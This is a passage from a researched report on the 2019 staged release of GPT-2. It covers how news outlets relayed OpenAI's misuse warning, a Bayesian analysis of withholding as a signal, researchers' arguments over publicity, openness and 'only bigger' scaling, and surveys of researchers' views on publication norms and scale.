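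OpenAI has the better case on rehearsal. Cameron described the release as practice for a time when publication norms would be very important. Someone who expects steady, rapid improvement rather than sudden jumps also has reason to practise early, and Cameron seems to have reasoned this way. Brundage's account of a release in steps is accurate for May to November but less so for February, when OpenAI had announced only one step.

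By 2026 OpenAI had moved some way towards Brundage's position. *Our principles* (2026) no longer mentions sudden jumps. It says the company was nervous about publishing GPT-2's weights because it was not sure how they would affect society, calls this "a misplaced worry" in retrospect, and says the episode led OpenAI to iterative deployment. OpenAI learned that the worry was misplaced partly by releasing the smaller models first and watching what people did with them. It did not have that information in February 2019, and waiting for it took nine months.

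Clark's version of the motive matters most for the spread of belief in scale, but OpenAI barely expressed it at the time. In the announcement, OpenAI warned that GPT-2 itself might produce spam and fake news. It only hinted that simply enlarging the model would lead to much stronger ones, with a sentence about growing concerns in one place and a hypothesis about computing power in another. Most outsiders therefore judged the warning by what GPT-2 could already do, which made it easy to dismiss. Someone who connected the two hints could conclude that the people who had seen the full model, and knew how it compared with the smaller ones, were already changing their habits to prepare for its successors.

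## How the warning became news

Most people who heard of GPT-2 in February 2019 read a news story about it rather than OpenAI's announcement, and that story was often based on another outlet's reporting. What they learned depended on what OpenAI gave reporters, what the reporters printed, and how much of it other outlets kept when they rewrote the story.

### The briefing

OpenAI first emailed selected journalists, who agreed not to publish before a set time. The Next Web, a technology news site that later described the email, called such an embargo "par for the course". An embargo gives reporters time to understand a technical subject without worrying that a rival will publish first. It also makes the stories appear together, so readers see the same subject in several places on the same day.

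About half of the email was about GPT-2, and the other half was about the ethics of releasing AI systems in general. The Next Web blamed this combination for much of the confusion that followed. OpenAI's representatives later said they had been more worried about text generators as a class than about GPT-2 itself.

OpenAI also gave several publications temporary access to the model, including The Verge, as James Vincent disclosed there in *OpenAI's New Multitalented AI Writes, Translates, and Slanders* (2019). MIT Technology Review and the news site Axios tested it too. VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* gives the fullest account of such a test and also draws on a phone briefing with Alec Radford. VentureBeat tried two versions, one trained on general web text and one trained further on Amazon product reviews, with menus for choosing the type of product and the star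 rating. When VentureBeat requested a five-star review of a phone, the second version produced one that praised the sound, called the plastic the best part and complained about the battery.

In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI explained that it had invited reporters in because it wanted journalists and policymakers to be able to "understand and verify" its work. Reporters could verify that the program wrote fluently, but they had no good way to judge whether it would help a propagandist. They also could not learn how much of its fluency came from its size by typing a few prompts into one model. They would have had to run the same prompts through the smaller models. Researchers who might have made such comparisons did not get the same early access, and some complained. The digital rights group EFF urged OpenAI to open the full model to at least academics.

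### The samples

Reporters covering GPT-2 needed examples of its writing, and OpenAI had supplied some good ones. GPT-2's tale of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes took up much of Cockburn's article in *The Independent*. More outlets reprinted another sample, about the theft of a train carriage full of nuclear material in Cincinnati. Kahn's *This Article Is Fake News. But It's Also The Work of AI* (2019) reprinted it for Bloomberg and *Fortune*. *The AI that can write a fake news story* (2019), in Malaysia's *The Star*, consisted of two paragraphs built around it. Even The Next Web reprinted it, in an article that made fun of the alarm.

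Kahn introduced the train story as the work of the AI "with no human guidance". That was true of the writing, but OpenAI had picked the sample by hand. The company maintained that its choices were not too unrepresentative. Cockburn did tell readers that the unicorn story had reportedly taken ten attempts.

A model that writes one good story in every ten tries has about a 65% chance of producing at least one in ten tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). A single excellent sample is therefore good evidence of what a model can do at its best, but not of what it usually does. The published samples also contained mistakes that a quick reader would miss. The unicorns had four horns, and the train story quoted a US energy secretary called Tom Hicks, although Rick Perry held the post. Neither Cockburn nor Kahn pointed these out.

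Reporters who tested GPT-2 themselves gave a more mixed account. MIT Technology Review's *An AI that writes convincing prose risks mass-producing fake news* (2019) opened with a false report, written by GPT-2 from a one-line prompt, that Russia had declared war on the United States, but warned that a lot of the output was "superficially coherent gibberish". When Vincent typed in an antisemitic sentence, the model produced more antisemitic text and cited a nonexistent book by Joseph Goebbels. David Luan, OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, told Vincent that the model had written an essay against recycling good enough to score well on a US college entrance test. Dario Amodei immediately added that it wrote this well only a small fraction of the time.

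### Publication and rewriting

The Verge, MIT Technology Review and VentureBeat published stories on 14 February. The Independent and The Star followed on the 15th, The Star with a short piece, and Axios and Fortune on the 16th. On the 18th The Star ran a longer story with a Washington dateline, *Researchers keeps wraps on automatic text generator to prevent misuse* (2019), which began by calling the program so good that its makers were keeping the details private. The Next Web gave a rough total of dozens of outlets.

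Many of these outlets had neither tested the model nor spoken to OpenAI, so they repeated what others had found and tended to drop the qualifications. In *MIT Technology Review*, Clark said that the technology could be used for disinformation if it matured, "and I'd give it one or two years". The Hustle's *OpenAI says its new robo-writer is too dangerous for public release* credited the quotation to the magazine but cut the time estimate without marking the omission. The Hustle also called GPT-2's writing "virtually indistinguishable from real journalism", but Vincent, who had used the program, found it "usually easily identifiable as non-human".

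ITPro's *OpenAI refuses to make its AI writer open source* repeated another of Clark's sentences from *MIT Technology Review* word for word, but presented it as something he had told the BBC. Clark may have repeated a prepared line, or one outlet may have copied another. Either way, readers who saw the quotation in both places could easily take it for two pieces of evidence. ITPro also called GPT-2 an "accidental creation", though OpenAI had set out to build a better language model and succeeded.

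Two rewrites of the story, Gizmodo's *Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator* and TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, kept the danger in their headlines. Both emphasized Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who no longer had any part in running it. Gizmodo linked the researchers' caution to Musk's view that AI is the "biggest existential threat" to humanity, a much larger claim than OpenAI's warning about spam and fake news.

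### Why withholding made news

Laboratories had often withheld models without making news, but OpenAI's reason for doing so was new. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019), a follow-up published on 21 February, described it as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety for keeping AI work secret. The reason also fit a story that reporters were already following, the spread of disinformation. Kahn began with Russian disinformation in the 2016 US election, and VentureBeat recalled that members of Congress had asked the intelligence agencies the previous September for a report on deepfakes.

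Withholding the full model also gave readers evidence about it. They could not inspect it, but they could judge it by how its makers behaved, just as customers might judge the fish by whether the restaurant's owner will eat it. Economists call an act that reveals hidden information this way a signal. Under Bayes' rule, how much a signal should change a belief depends on how much more likely the signal is if the belief is true than if it is false.

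Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a newly announced model is a large advance. Suppose too that a laboratory would withhold the model 50% of the time if it were a large advance and 10% of the time if it were not. All these numbers are invented. Write A for "the model is a large advance" and W for "the laboratory withholds it". Then:

P(A | W) = (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.05 / 0.14 ≈ 0.36

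Out of 1,000 such announcements, 100 would concern large advances, and laboratories would withhold 50 of those models. They would also withhold 90 of the other 900. Of the 140 withheld models, 50 would be large advances, or about 36%. Learning only that a model was withheld would therefore raise a reader's confidence that it was a large advance from 10% to about 36%.

The calculation changes if the laboratory wants publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described a theory then in circulation that OpenAI withheld the model because it knew the press would give more space to a dangerous AI, and that the coverage would make both OpenAI and its safety work better known. A laboratory with that motive would withhold a model whether or not it was a large advance. The probability of withholding is then 100% in either case, so the reader's estimate that the model is a large advance stays at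 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%.

KDnuggets' main evidence was that OpenAI had courted journalists, which a laboratory hoping for an honest debate would do as well. Few readers in 2019 could have been certain either way, so the realistic case lies in between. Keep the invented numbers, and let the reader start with some suspicion that this laboratory would withhold anything for publicity:

| Suspicion of a publicity stunt before the news | Belief in a large advance after the news | Suspicion of a publicity stunt after the news |
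|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36% | 0% |
| 20% | 19% | 64% |
| 50% | 13% | 88% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |

If a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the laboratory is seeking publicity, learning that it withheld the model raises their belief in the model only from 10% to 19%, while their suspicion of the laboratory more than triples. In the example, a publicity-seeker always withholds and an honest laboratory does so only 14% of the time, so for this reader, withholding is more likely to come from a publicity-seeker. Two people who reason equally well could therefore react differently to the same headline, one mostly impressed by GPT-2 and the other mostly annoyed with OpenAI, just because they trusted OpenAI to different degrees beforehand.

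Shevlane found that many AI researchers heard OpenAI's warning as a boast. He explains that a new and powerful ability usually earns a laboratory credit and may also create the risk, so a laboratory can hardly announce the risk without seeming to claim credit. University researchers already felt that company laboratories marketed their papers too well, so they were ready to hear the warning this way.

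A laboratory with a mediocre model also loses little by withholding it, since few people will miss it. That should have made readers more doubtful. But OpenAI made its warning more credible by publishing its method and scores, releasing the smallest model and letting reporters try a larger one. It also knew that other groups could build something similar within months and expose a false claim.

People with better evidence needed the signal less. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher who had once written a much simpler text generator, called the "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought but described GPT-2's text as astoundingly humanlike. Because she could judge the writing for herself, she could accept the model's ability without sharing the alarm. The signal mattered most to people who knew little about language models, and nearly everyone was in that position in February 2019.

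### What reached readers

The warning was about GPT-2's power, not its size. To start to believe in scaling, a reader also had to learn that the advance came from making an existing design larger, or that making it larger still would bring further gains.

The table below, compiled for this report, counts how many of eight early articles meet each of three tests. The first is whether the headline and opening concern misuse or withholding rather than what the model can do. The other two cover what readers could have learned about scale: whether the article presents GPT-2 as mainly a larger version of earlier work, and whether it reports that more data or computing power should make such models better. Seven of the articles are described above. The eighth is Axios' *Text is the next horizon for deepfakes* (2019), the site's first story on GPT-2.

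| Article | Date (2019) | Leads with | A larger version of earlier work? | More data or computing power will help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent, The Verge | 14 February | Ability | No | Next step is more data, result unknown |
| MIT Technology Review | 14 February | Danger | No | No |
| VentureBeat | 14 February | Ability | Partly | Open question |
| Cockburn, *The Independent* | 15 February | Danger | No | No |
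| Axios | 16 February | Danger | No | Yes |
| Kahn, Bloomberg and *Fortune* | 16 February | Danger | No | No |
| Axios, follow-up | 21 February | Danger | Yes | No |
| The Next Web | After 19 February | Danger, to mock it | Yes | No |

Six of the eight articles led with the danger of GPT-2. Two clearly described it as a scaled-up version of earlier work, and one clearly said that more data and computing power would probably improve it. No article clearly did both. None reported the steady improvement across the four model sizes, which was OpenAI's best evidence for scaling.

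The count is small, and another reader might code some entries differently. It weights obscure and popular articles equally and includes Axios twice. It also leaves out the launch stories in *Wired*, *The Guardian* and the BBC, which had very large audiences. *The Guardian* quoted Amodei on how much bigger the model and its dataset were, so adding its story would make the press's record on reporting size look somewhat better, but it would not change the finding that danger usually came first.

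The two clear descriptions of GPT-2 appeared about a week after the announcement, once the backlash had begun, and both used the model's size to play down its importance. Axios wrote that the researchers admitted they had "simply used a scaled-up version of previous work", and concluded that somebody else could probably reproduce it fairly cheaply. The Next Web explained that OpenAI had added computers and data and got better text than from its previous, smaller model, and called this "kind of boring". That explanation contains the central lesson of GPT-2, but The Next Web offered it as a reason to stop paying attention.

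The earlier stories came closer to the lesson when their writers had spoken to OpenAI. An Axios story about deepfakes contained nearly all of the weak form of belief in scale. It attributed the program's convincing prose partly to amounts of data and computing power that poorer research groups could not afford. It then reported that Clark expected the writing to keep improving as OpenAI added more of both, and that he suggested people ask what such systems might do in several years.

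VentureBeat covered the research in more depth. It reported that the new models were up to 12 times the size of OpenAI's previous one, but credited much of their performance to the transformer design, which GPT-1 had also used. Jeffrey Wu, Radford's co-author, said he wanted to see whether the performance curve would level off, in which case the field would need new ideas, or whether "just increasing scale keeps giving us gains". Luan told Vincent that the next step was simply to train GPT-2 on more data, and that OpenAI was interested "and maybe a little scared" to see what would happen.

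OpenAI's staff talked to reporters about scale, sometimes more plainly than the announcement had. These remarks came from interviews and usually appeared well down the article. Outlets that worked from the published samples had no interviews to draw on. Cockburn and Kahn mentioned neither larger models nor more computing power. The less directly a story drew on the original briefing, the more likely it was to contain only a sample, a warning and a mention of Elon Musk.

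Some readers drew a different lesson, which also made AI look more promising. Vincent was more impressed by GPT-2's flexibility than by its fluency, because one program could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each. Jeremy Howard, who had built similar language models, told him that a program could seem to understand a lot about the world "just by having it read". Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, told MIT Technology Review that such general learning systems were the future, and that nobody needed AI to make fake news. These comments encouraged belief in general-purpose language models, but someone who accepted them could still have expected the next advance to come from a cleverer design.

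VentureBeat and The Verge would probably have covered a capable new model from OpenAI without any warning, though perhaps at less length. Both led with what GPT-2 could do, and VentureBeat discussed it alongside recent language tools from Google and Facebook. *The Independent* and TechRadar seem much less likely to have reported a laboratory's improved perplexity scores. The warning mainly carried the story beyond the technology press, to readers whose news sources were the least likely to mention scale.

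### Attention as a hazard

Publicity of this kind can cause harm even when it is true. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He described several ways this can happen, and three of them apply to GPT-2.

A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb, where merely showing that one could work made others more likely to try. An attention hazard comes from "the mere drawing of attention" to especially potent ideas or data, even if they are already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search a huge number of options for the good ones, and publicly discussing the most worrying options shortens the search. Bostrom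 added that trying to suppress an idea often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. He cited *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

GPT-2's weights were the data hazard, and withholding them reduced it. But OpenAI published in full the idea that a known type of program, made larger, could write a coherent page. Withholding the weights did nothing to contain that idea, which would also have spread under an open release, so its spread belongs mostly to the model effect. The extra attention that the warning attracted belongs to the release effect.

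Howard's own post the next day, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), gives some evidence on which of these mattered more. He argued that, in developing a technology, showing that a problem can be solved is usually harder than solving the particular engineering problem. He had been warning for some time about the misuse of language models, but by his account the wider community took notice only when OpenAI "actually showed what can be done in practice". However, OpenAI's demonstration also had an embargoed press campaign behind it, which Howard's earlier warnings did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstration.

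Bostrom was writing about enemies, but anyone choosing among many possible projects faces the same kind of search. A researcher looking for a topic or an investor looking for a company could also take the headlines as a hint. The headlines drew attention to machine-written text, but people had to look further to learn that scale had improved it.

The harmful form of this effect was discussion of misuse, which OpenAI found on public forums. OpenAI blamed the discussion on the February coverage and saw it decline by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues recorded only a few explicit public plans for misuse.

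Solaiman and colleagues gave no weekly counts of posts, so readers cannot check how closely discussion of misuse followed the news coverage. OpenAI also published the small model on the day the stories appeared, so some people may have discussed misuse because they had tried the model. Later events favour OpenAI's explanation that the coverage prompted the discussion. If the discussion had depended mainly on what people could download, it should have grown as OpenAI released better models in May, August and November. Programmers also made GPT-2 easier to reach by building tools for using it on Reddit and the chat service Discord. Yet by November, the researchers had still found only discussion of misuse, chiefly spam and phishing, and interest had faded among the people OpenAI could observe.

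## How AI researchers argued about the release

Many AI researchers disliked how OpenAI released GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard summarized the reaction of academics in language processing as two complaints: that GPT-2 was nothing special and the press should have ignored it, and that OpenAI had withheld it only to make it look special. The complaint about motive caused most of the anger, but the complaint that GPT-2 was nothing special matters more for belief in scaling, because critics usually supported it by pointing out that OpenAI had just made an existing model bigger.

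### The publicity charge

Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher at the California Institute of Technology and the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of using claims about danger as clickbait. Others, including the language researcher Yoav Goldberg, joked about the decision. Jack Clark replied to Anandkumar by repeating OpenAI's worries about misuse. Zachary Lipton, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, described the exchange a few days later in an essay, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019).

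Anandkumar had objected to the press campaign, but Clark's reply defended only the warning. He had been more frank about the campaign on the day of the announcement, when he told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI was deliberately leading with the risk. Both sides therefore agreed that OpenAI had sought coverage, but they disagreed about whether it also had a sincere reason.

Lipton thought both sides could be partly right. OpenAI's staff had talked about misuse for years, so the fake articles might really have alarmed them. But he also thought OpenAI had a habit of using its blog to push immature work into the news. He cited a *New York Times* story about an OpenAI result he found unsurprising, that a program trained on the wrong objective learns behaviour its makers don't want. He also blamed newsrooms. He argued that readers will click on AI stories whatever has happened that week, and that overworked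 journalists meet the demand by drawing on the blogs of famous laboratories, which they find just reliable enough.

A commenter on the essay objected that OpenAI had already explained its decision, saying that it expected others to reproduce the model and hoped only to gain some time for discussion. Lipton replied that trying to address a question is not the same as answering it convincingly. He thought that withholding this particular model achieved nothing and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious conversation about misuse.

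Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University who had interned at OpenAI in 2017, gave the fullest defence in the essay that KDnuggets republished. He granted that OpenAI had a strong incentive to seek attention. It was still a non-profit in February 2019, so publicity could bring in donations as well as prestige. He believed its stated reasons mainly because he knew many of the people involved, but readers who didn't know them couldn't judge OpenAI on that basis.

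Lowe's better argument was that researchers would sooner or later build something that people could seriously abuse, and the field had no shared rules for that case. He wrote that this was true even if greed or hype drove OpenAI. One critic had praised the laboratory DeepMind for releasing WaveNet, a program that produces realistic speech, without a similar fuss. Lowe pointed out that DeepMind's first announcement of WaveNet had not discussed ethics at all. He proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for researchers to go through before publishing.

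This is only a partial answer to Lipton. Lowe was right that the field should discuss the risk of misuse even if OpenAI's motive was bad, because a bad motive would not make the risk smaller. But the motive does affect how much outsiders should infer about GPT-2 from OpenAI's decision to withhold it, and most outsiders had little other evidence.

Within about a week of the announcement, Anandkumar and other critics discussed the release with Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI in a live panel, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI’s New Language Model*, held by the podcast TWIML.

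### The case for openness

Other critics accepted that OpenAI's motives were sincere but argued that the decision was still wrong. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, published an open letter there titled *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, which do physical harm, and deceptive ones, which influence people's beliefs. Governments have to restrict the materials and knowledge behind nuclear weapons, because knowing about the weapons does not protect anyone from fallout. People who know about a deception, however, are better protected against it. Stalin could deceive people by having his enemies erased from photographs because few realised that photographs could be altered. Zhang argued that faked pictures do far less damage now that almost everyone has heard of Photoshop.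 He expected people to become similarly sceptical of text, and concluded that knowledge of what GPT-2 could do should be as public as possible.

That reasoning supports publicity better than it supports releasing the weights. A very large audience learned from the February headlines that programs could write fake news, even though OpenAI had not published the full model. Zhang answered that few people outside the field read OpenAI's blog, while the things people build with open models can become popular, as a website of computer-generated faces had. But in GPT-2's case, the press had already reached people outside the field.

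Scepticism also helps less against large numbers of fakes than against a single convincing one. Lowe argued that disinformation campaigns work because people are swayed by how many others seem to hold an opinion. A reader who knows that some comments under an article are fake still can't tell which ones, or how many real people share the opinion.

Zhang also argued that other scientists check and extend results quickly when they can download them, and that a reputable laboratory that withholds its model makes it easier for a less honest one to make claims that nobody can verify. He distrusted the published samples because OpenAI had picked both the prompts and the outputs, and because readers would forgive some nonsense in a reply to a prompt about English-speaking unicorns.

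Alec Radford then told Zhang that the letter linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. Zhang corrected it and conceded that the raw samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones than he had thought, though he still thought GPT-2 was far from human coherence. He is one of the few critics recorded as revising an opinion of the model during the dispute, and he did so because he saw more of its output.

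The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) criticized OpenAI for comparing its decision to responsible disclosure. Security researchers keep a flaw quiet only until the manufacturer has fixed it, but no manufacturer could fix the public's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. EFF also complained that OpenAI had listed risks without rigorously assessing them. It feared that other companies would treat the decision as permission to publish less, in a field where a few rich laboratories already held most of the computing power.

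Howard used the same comparison but viewed delay more favourably. He wrote that releasing a powerful text generator without warning would resemble a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw that defenders have had no time to prepare for. He was not sure he wanted to make such releases normal. He expected OpenAI's decision to give everyone at least a couple of months to think.

Howard then estimated who would lack access in the meantime. Training a similar model would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error, based on renting ten servers with eight graphics processors each for a month at about $5,300 per server. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Small organisations would struggle to pay for the faster option, but a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which Howard considered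 the most likely serious abuser, could easily afford it. He also thought the only practical defence was for many people to use the same tools to detect and answer false text, which they could not do without the model. He ended the post without deciding whether OpenAI should release it.

EFF and Howard were each partly right. The delay did not produce the equivalent of a repair, since even OpenAI's detector was too unreliable to use by itself. But it gave OpenAI's partners time to study the model, and from May OpenAI's schedule was closer to what Zhang and EFF had wanted.

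By August the tone had softened. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected opinions on the first six months. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry group to which OpenAI belonged, called the staged release a useful experiment. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought it had not been much use for GPT-2, because others could replicate the work so easily, but that it might set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His institute had adopted a staged release for its language model, Grover. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, was the most critical. He argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the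 best tools available for spotting text that similar models had written.

Clark's defence had also changed by then. He told the magazine that AI researchers would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that since none existed, OpenAI was creating one. That argument would hold even if GPT-2 were harmless. It is a fairly good reply to Huyen and Etzioni, because a rehearsal can be useful even when the model is easy to copy, but a weak reply to Cohen, who complained that the rehearsal had a downside.

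### "Only bigger"

Almost everyone in the dispute agreed that GPT-2 contained no important new method. Lipton called it a "slightly bigger, slightly more coherent language model", and wrote that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have taken the same step within a month or two. Howard also saw no real algorithmic leap. Lowe wrote in KDnuggets that OpenAI was "just scaling up" earlier research, and put the phrase in quotation marks because critics were using it as a put-down.

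The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. Set out in steps, the argument for scale runs like this:

1. GPT-2 has nearly the same design as GPT-1.
2. GPT-2 writes far better than earlier programs.
3. So most of the improvement came from its greater size and its larger, more varied training text.
4. A still larger model, with more text, will therefore improve again.

Critics insisted that GPT-2 contained no new mechanism, which was also the first premise of the argument for scale. If OpenAI had invented one, nobody could have said how much of the improvement came from size. The critics and the believers in scale really disagreed about the second premise, which concerned how big the improvement was.

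Researchers came to GPT-2 with different experience of earlier systems. Lowe had worked on dialogue programs and remembered searching their output in late 2016 for a single sentence that made sense in context. GPT-2's unicorn story shocked him. He also checked whether the model might be stitching together memorised passages. Radford and colleagues reported that GPT-2's samples shared fewer word sequences with its training text than human writing from the test set did.

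Lipton had seen more of the intermediate steps. He had trained programs to write fake product reviews in 2015 and had considered the technology a risk ever since. In December 2018 a Google team used the transformer design to compose piano music, and he was surprised by how coherent the music stayed over long stretches. When GPT-2 did something similar with text two months later, he found the results "interesting but not surprising". His account suggests that much of what OpenAI announced was already familiar to him from earlier work.

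Some people found it obvious that more data and computing power would give a better model, but Lowe replied that this was easy to say afterwards. He did not think a colleague would have believed him if he had shown them the unicorn story the day before the announcement and said that a program wrote it. People can expect a trend and still be surprised by how far it has gone, so he considered measuring it "an important contribution in its own right". Howard thought academics undervalued such work because their field publishes papers for technical innovations. "Only bigger" is a fair criticism of a paper by that standard, but it is little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do.

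Step 4 attracted much less attention. Lowe expected AI systems to become more competent eventually but did not tie this to their size, and Howard's post discussed only what GPT-2 had already demonstrated. As Zhang noted in The Gradient, Google had shown that BERT's method of using the words on both sides of a gap beat GPT-1's left-to-right reading regardless of model size. That result gave researchers a respectable reason to expect the next advance to come from a better design, even if they accepted that size had improved GPT-2.

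Some people without a professional stake saw immediately what GPT-2 implied about scale. On the day of the announcement, a user of the discussion site MetaFilter found it "somewhat depressing that there's no big new idea" and that a relatively simple network was apparently the key to the best results.

The decision to withhold GPT-2 probably led more researchers to hear that it was only a bigger version of earlier models, because it gave them a reason to argue over whether the model deserved the attention. But they mostly heard this as a criticism. Lowe worried that sarcasm from famous researchers would teach newcomers to dismiss the social impact of AI, since newcomers tend to absorb such judgements without examining them, as he had done as a master's student. They could as easily have learned to dismiss large models, so the release may have weakened belief in scale among academics.

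Researchers also scoffed at GPT-3, which OpenAI published with no comparable publicity. This suggests that annoyance at the press campaign explains little of their dismissal of GPT-2, especially if they dismissed both models in much the same terms. But some of the scoffing at GPT-3 may have been left over from 2019. Within half a year of GPT-3's release, Gwern Branwen recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers were explaining that they had predicted the result all along. By 2022 they found it boringly obvious that larger models do better, and called it mere engineering.

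### The early converts

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander was among the first prominent writers to treat GPT-2 as a step towards general intelligence. His blog, Slate Star Codex, had many readers in technology and among people worried about advanced AI. Four days after the announcement, he published *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019), which drew on two of OpenAI's samples, a homework essay on the American Civil War and a battle scene with characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. Nobody had told the program that a story with Legolas and Gimli should also include Aragorn, Gandalf and a ring, or that the heroes should win and then make speeches. Alexander inferred that a program cannot learn to predict language well without learning something about the world that language describes.

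Alexander acknowledged that the story had flaws. Characters appeared and vanished, and it was inconsistent about whether there were one or two rings. He thought it read like a dream, and he had a theory why. Some neuroscientists hold that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input, and that in dreams it keeps predicting without any input to correct it. GPT-2 also makes predictions, and when it writes, it has only its own earlier words to go on. Alexander offered several versions of the comparison and admitted that he did not fully understand some of them. In the simplest version, dreams and GPT-2's stories are both what a weak prediction machine produces, and a brain running at 5% of its capacity is about as good as the best AI of 2019.

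A machine learning researcher wrote to Alexander that GPT-2 was only a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher" that blended up the internet. Alexander replied in *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence*, which the SSC Podcast (2019), an audio version of the blog, carried on 21 February. He described a series of plagiarists. The laziest copies a sentence word for word, a more careful one changes a few words, and a still more careful one changes the structure. The best keeps only the underlying idea and expresses it in new words, at which point people stop calling it plagiarism. On this view, people also blend their experience, but more finely. Alexander thought GPT-2 was doing the same thing, but less well because it was "not as powerful" as a human brain.

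If GPT-2 differs from a person only in power, not in kind, then more power should narrow the gap. That is close to the strong form of belief in scale, although Alexander wrote here about power in general, not parameters or budgets. The argument is weakest where it infers a shared mechanism from a shared task. Two systems can predict words in very different ways, and a story that confuses the number of rings could equally come from a weak mind or a good imitation of surface patterns.

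Alexander based this case on the samples, the technical paper and a theory of the brain he had already written about. His first essay does not mention that OpenAI had withheld the model, and his argument about dreams and plagiarists does not depend on it. A full open release would have given him the same material and more. Still, the news coverage may have led him to look at GPT-2 sooner or brought his essays more readers. The forum post *Implications of GPT-2* also started from the model's ability. Its author was impressed enough to suggest that a future version might imitate AI safety researchers so well that copies of them could work on the safety problem.

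The news coverage changed at least one expert's opinion of what language models could do. A communication researcher at Northwestern University, who had published on machine learning decades earlier, commented under Lipton's essay that he had partly fallen for the hype and was glad of the correction. But he added that he hadn't known programs could now write long, coherent passages, and suggested that specialists had lost sight of how remarkable this was. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about such progress, though not through a splashy press release. This is only one comment, and it concerns the models' abilities rather than their size, but it shows how publicity could inform an educated reader who no longer followed the technical literature.

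It is harder to tell whether Branwen was an early convert. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the best-known statement of Branwen's view, appeared after GPT-3 and relies on that model's scaling curves and its unexpected ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. It therefore does not show what Branwen concluded in February 2019. Like Alexander, Branwen argued from results, not from any laboratory's caution. The essay calls the scaling hypothesis unpopular and hard to prove in advance, and predicts that few organisations would change their research because of GPT-3, much less start an arms race. That prediction was wrong, but it at least suggests that Branwen was not exaggerating the idea's popularity to win converts.

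Branwen also observed that the public noticed GPT-3 only after OpenAI let some people experiment with it live. This is some evidence that withholding the full GPT-2 kept some people from adopting the scaling view.

### What the surveys found

Only a small part of the field argued in public. Two surveys reached larger groups, but neither measured the effect of GPT-2's release.

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. They contacted 3,030 people between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities and had somewhat fewer citations.

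The survey asked whether research institutions should practise pre-publication review, meaning a firm norm of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing before they publish. In all, 59% of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Respondents also rated how openly researchers should share different parts of their work. While 84% said researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Each person rated three of seven items, chosen at random, so these two figures are each based on roughly 225 answers.

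OpenAI had described its method and withheld its trained model, so it had not broken a rule that most of these researchers held. They may still have disapproved. Someone who supports reviewing research before publication may think that a proper review would have cleared GPT-2, and respondents could also say that researchers need a very strong reason not to share. Still, the result makes the hostility on Twitter look less representative. Zhang and colleagues mentioned GPT-2 only as background and asked these questions once, so their survey cannot show whether support for review had risen or fallen since February.

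The other survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) directly about scale. It ran in May and June 2022 and drew 480 complete responses. The analysis used the 327 from people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, about 5% of all researchers who met that criterion. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement and then guessed how many of their colleagues would.

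| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Some model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |

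The 30-point gap in the top row was the largest in the survey. Some of it may reflect uncertainty, since respondents chose among five 20-point bands and random guesses would average 50%. But they underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed that the field focuses too much on scale, so they overestimated enthusiasm for scaling on both statements.

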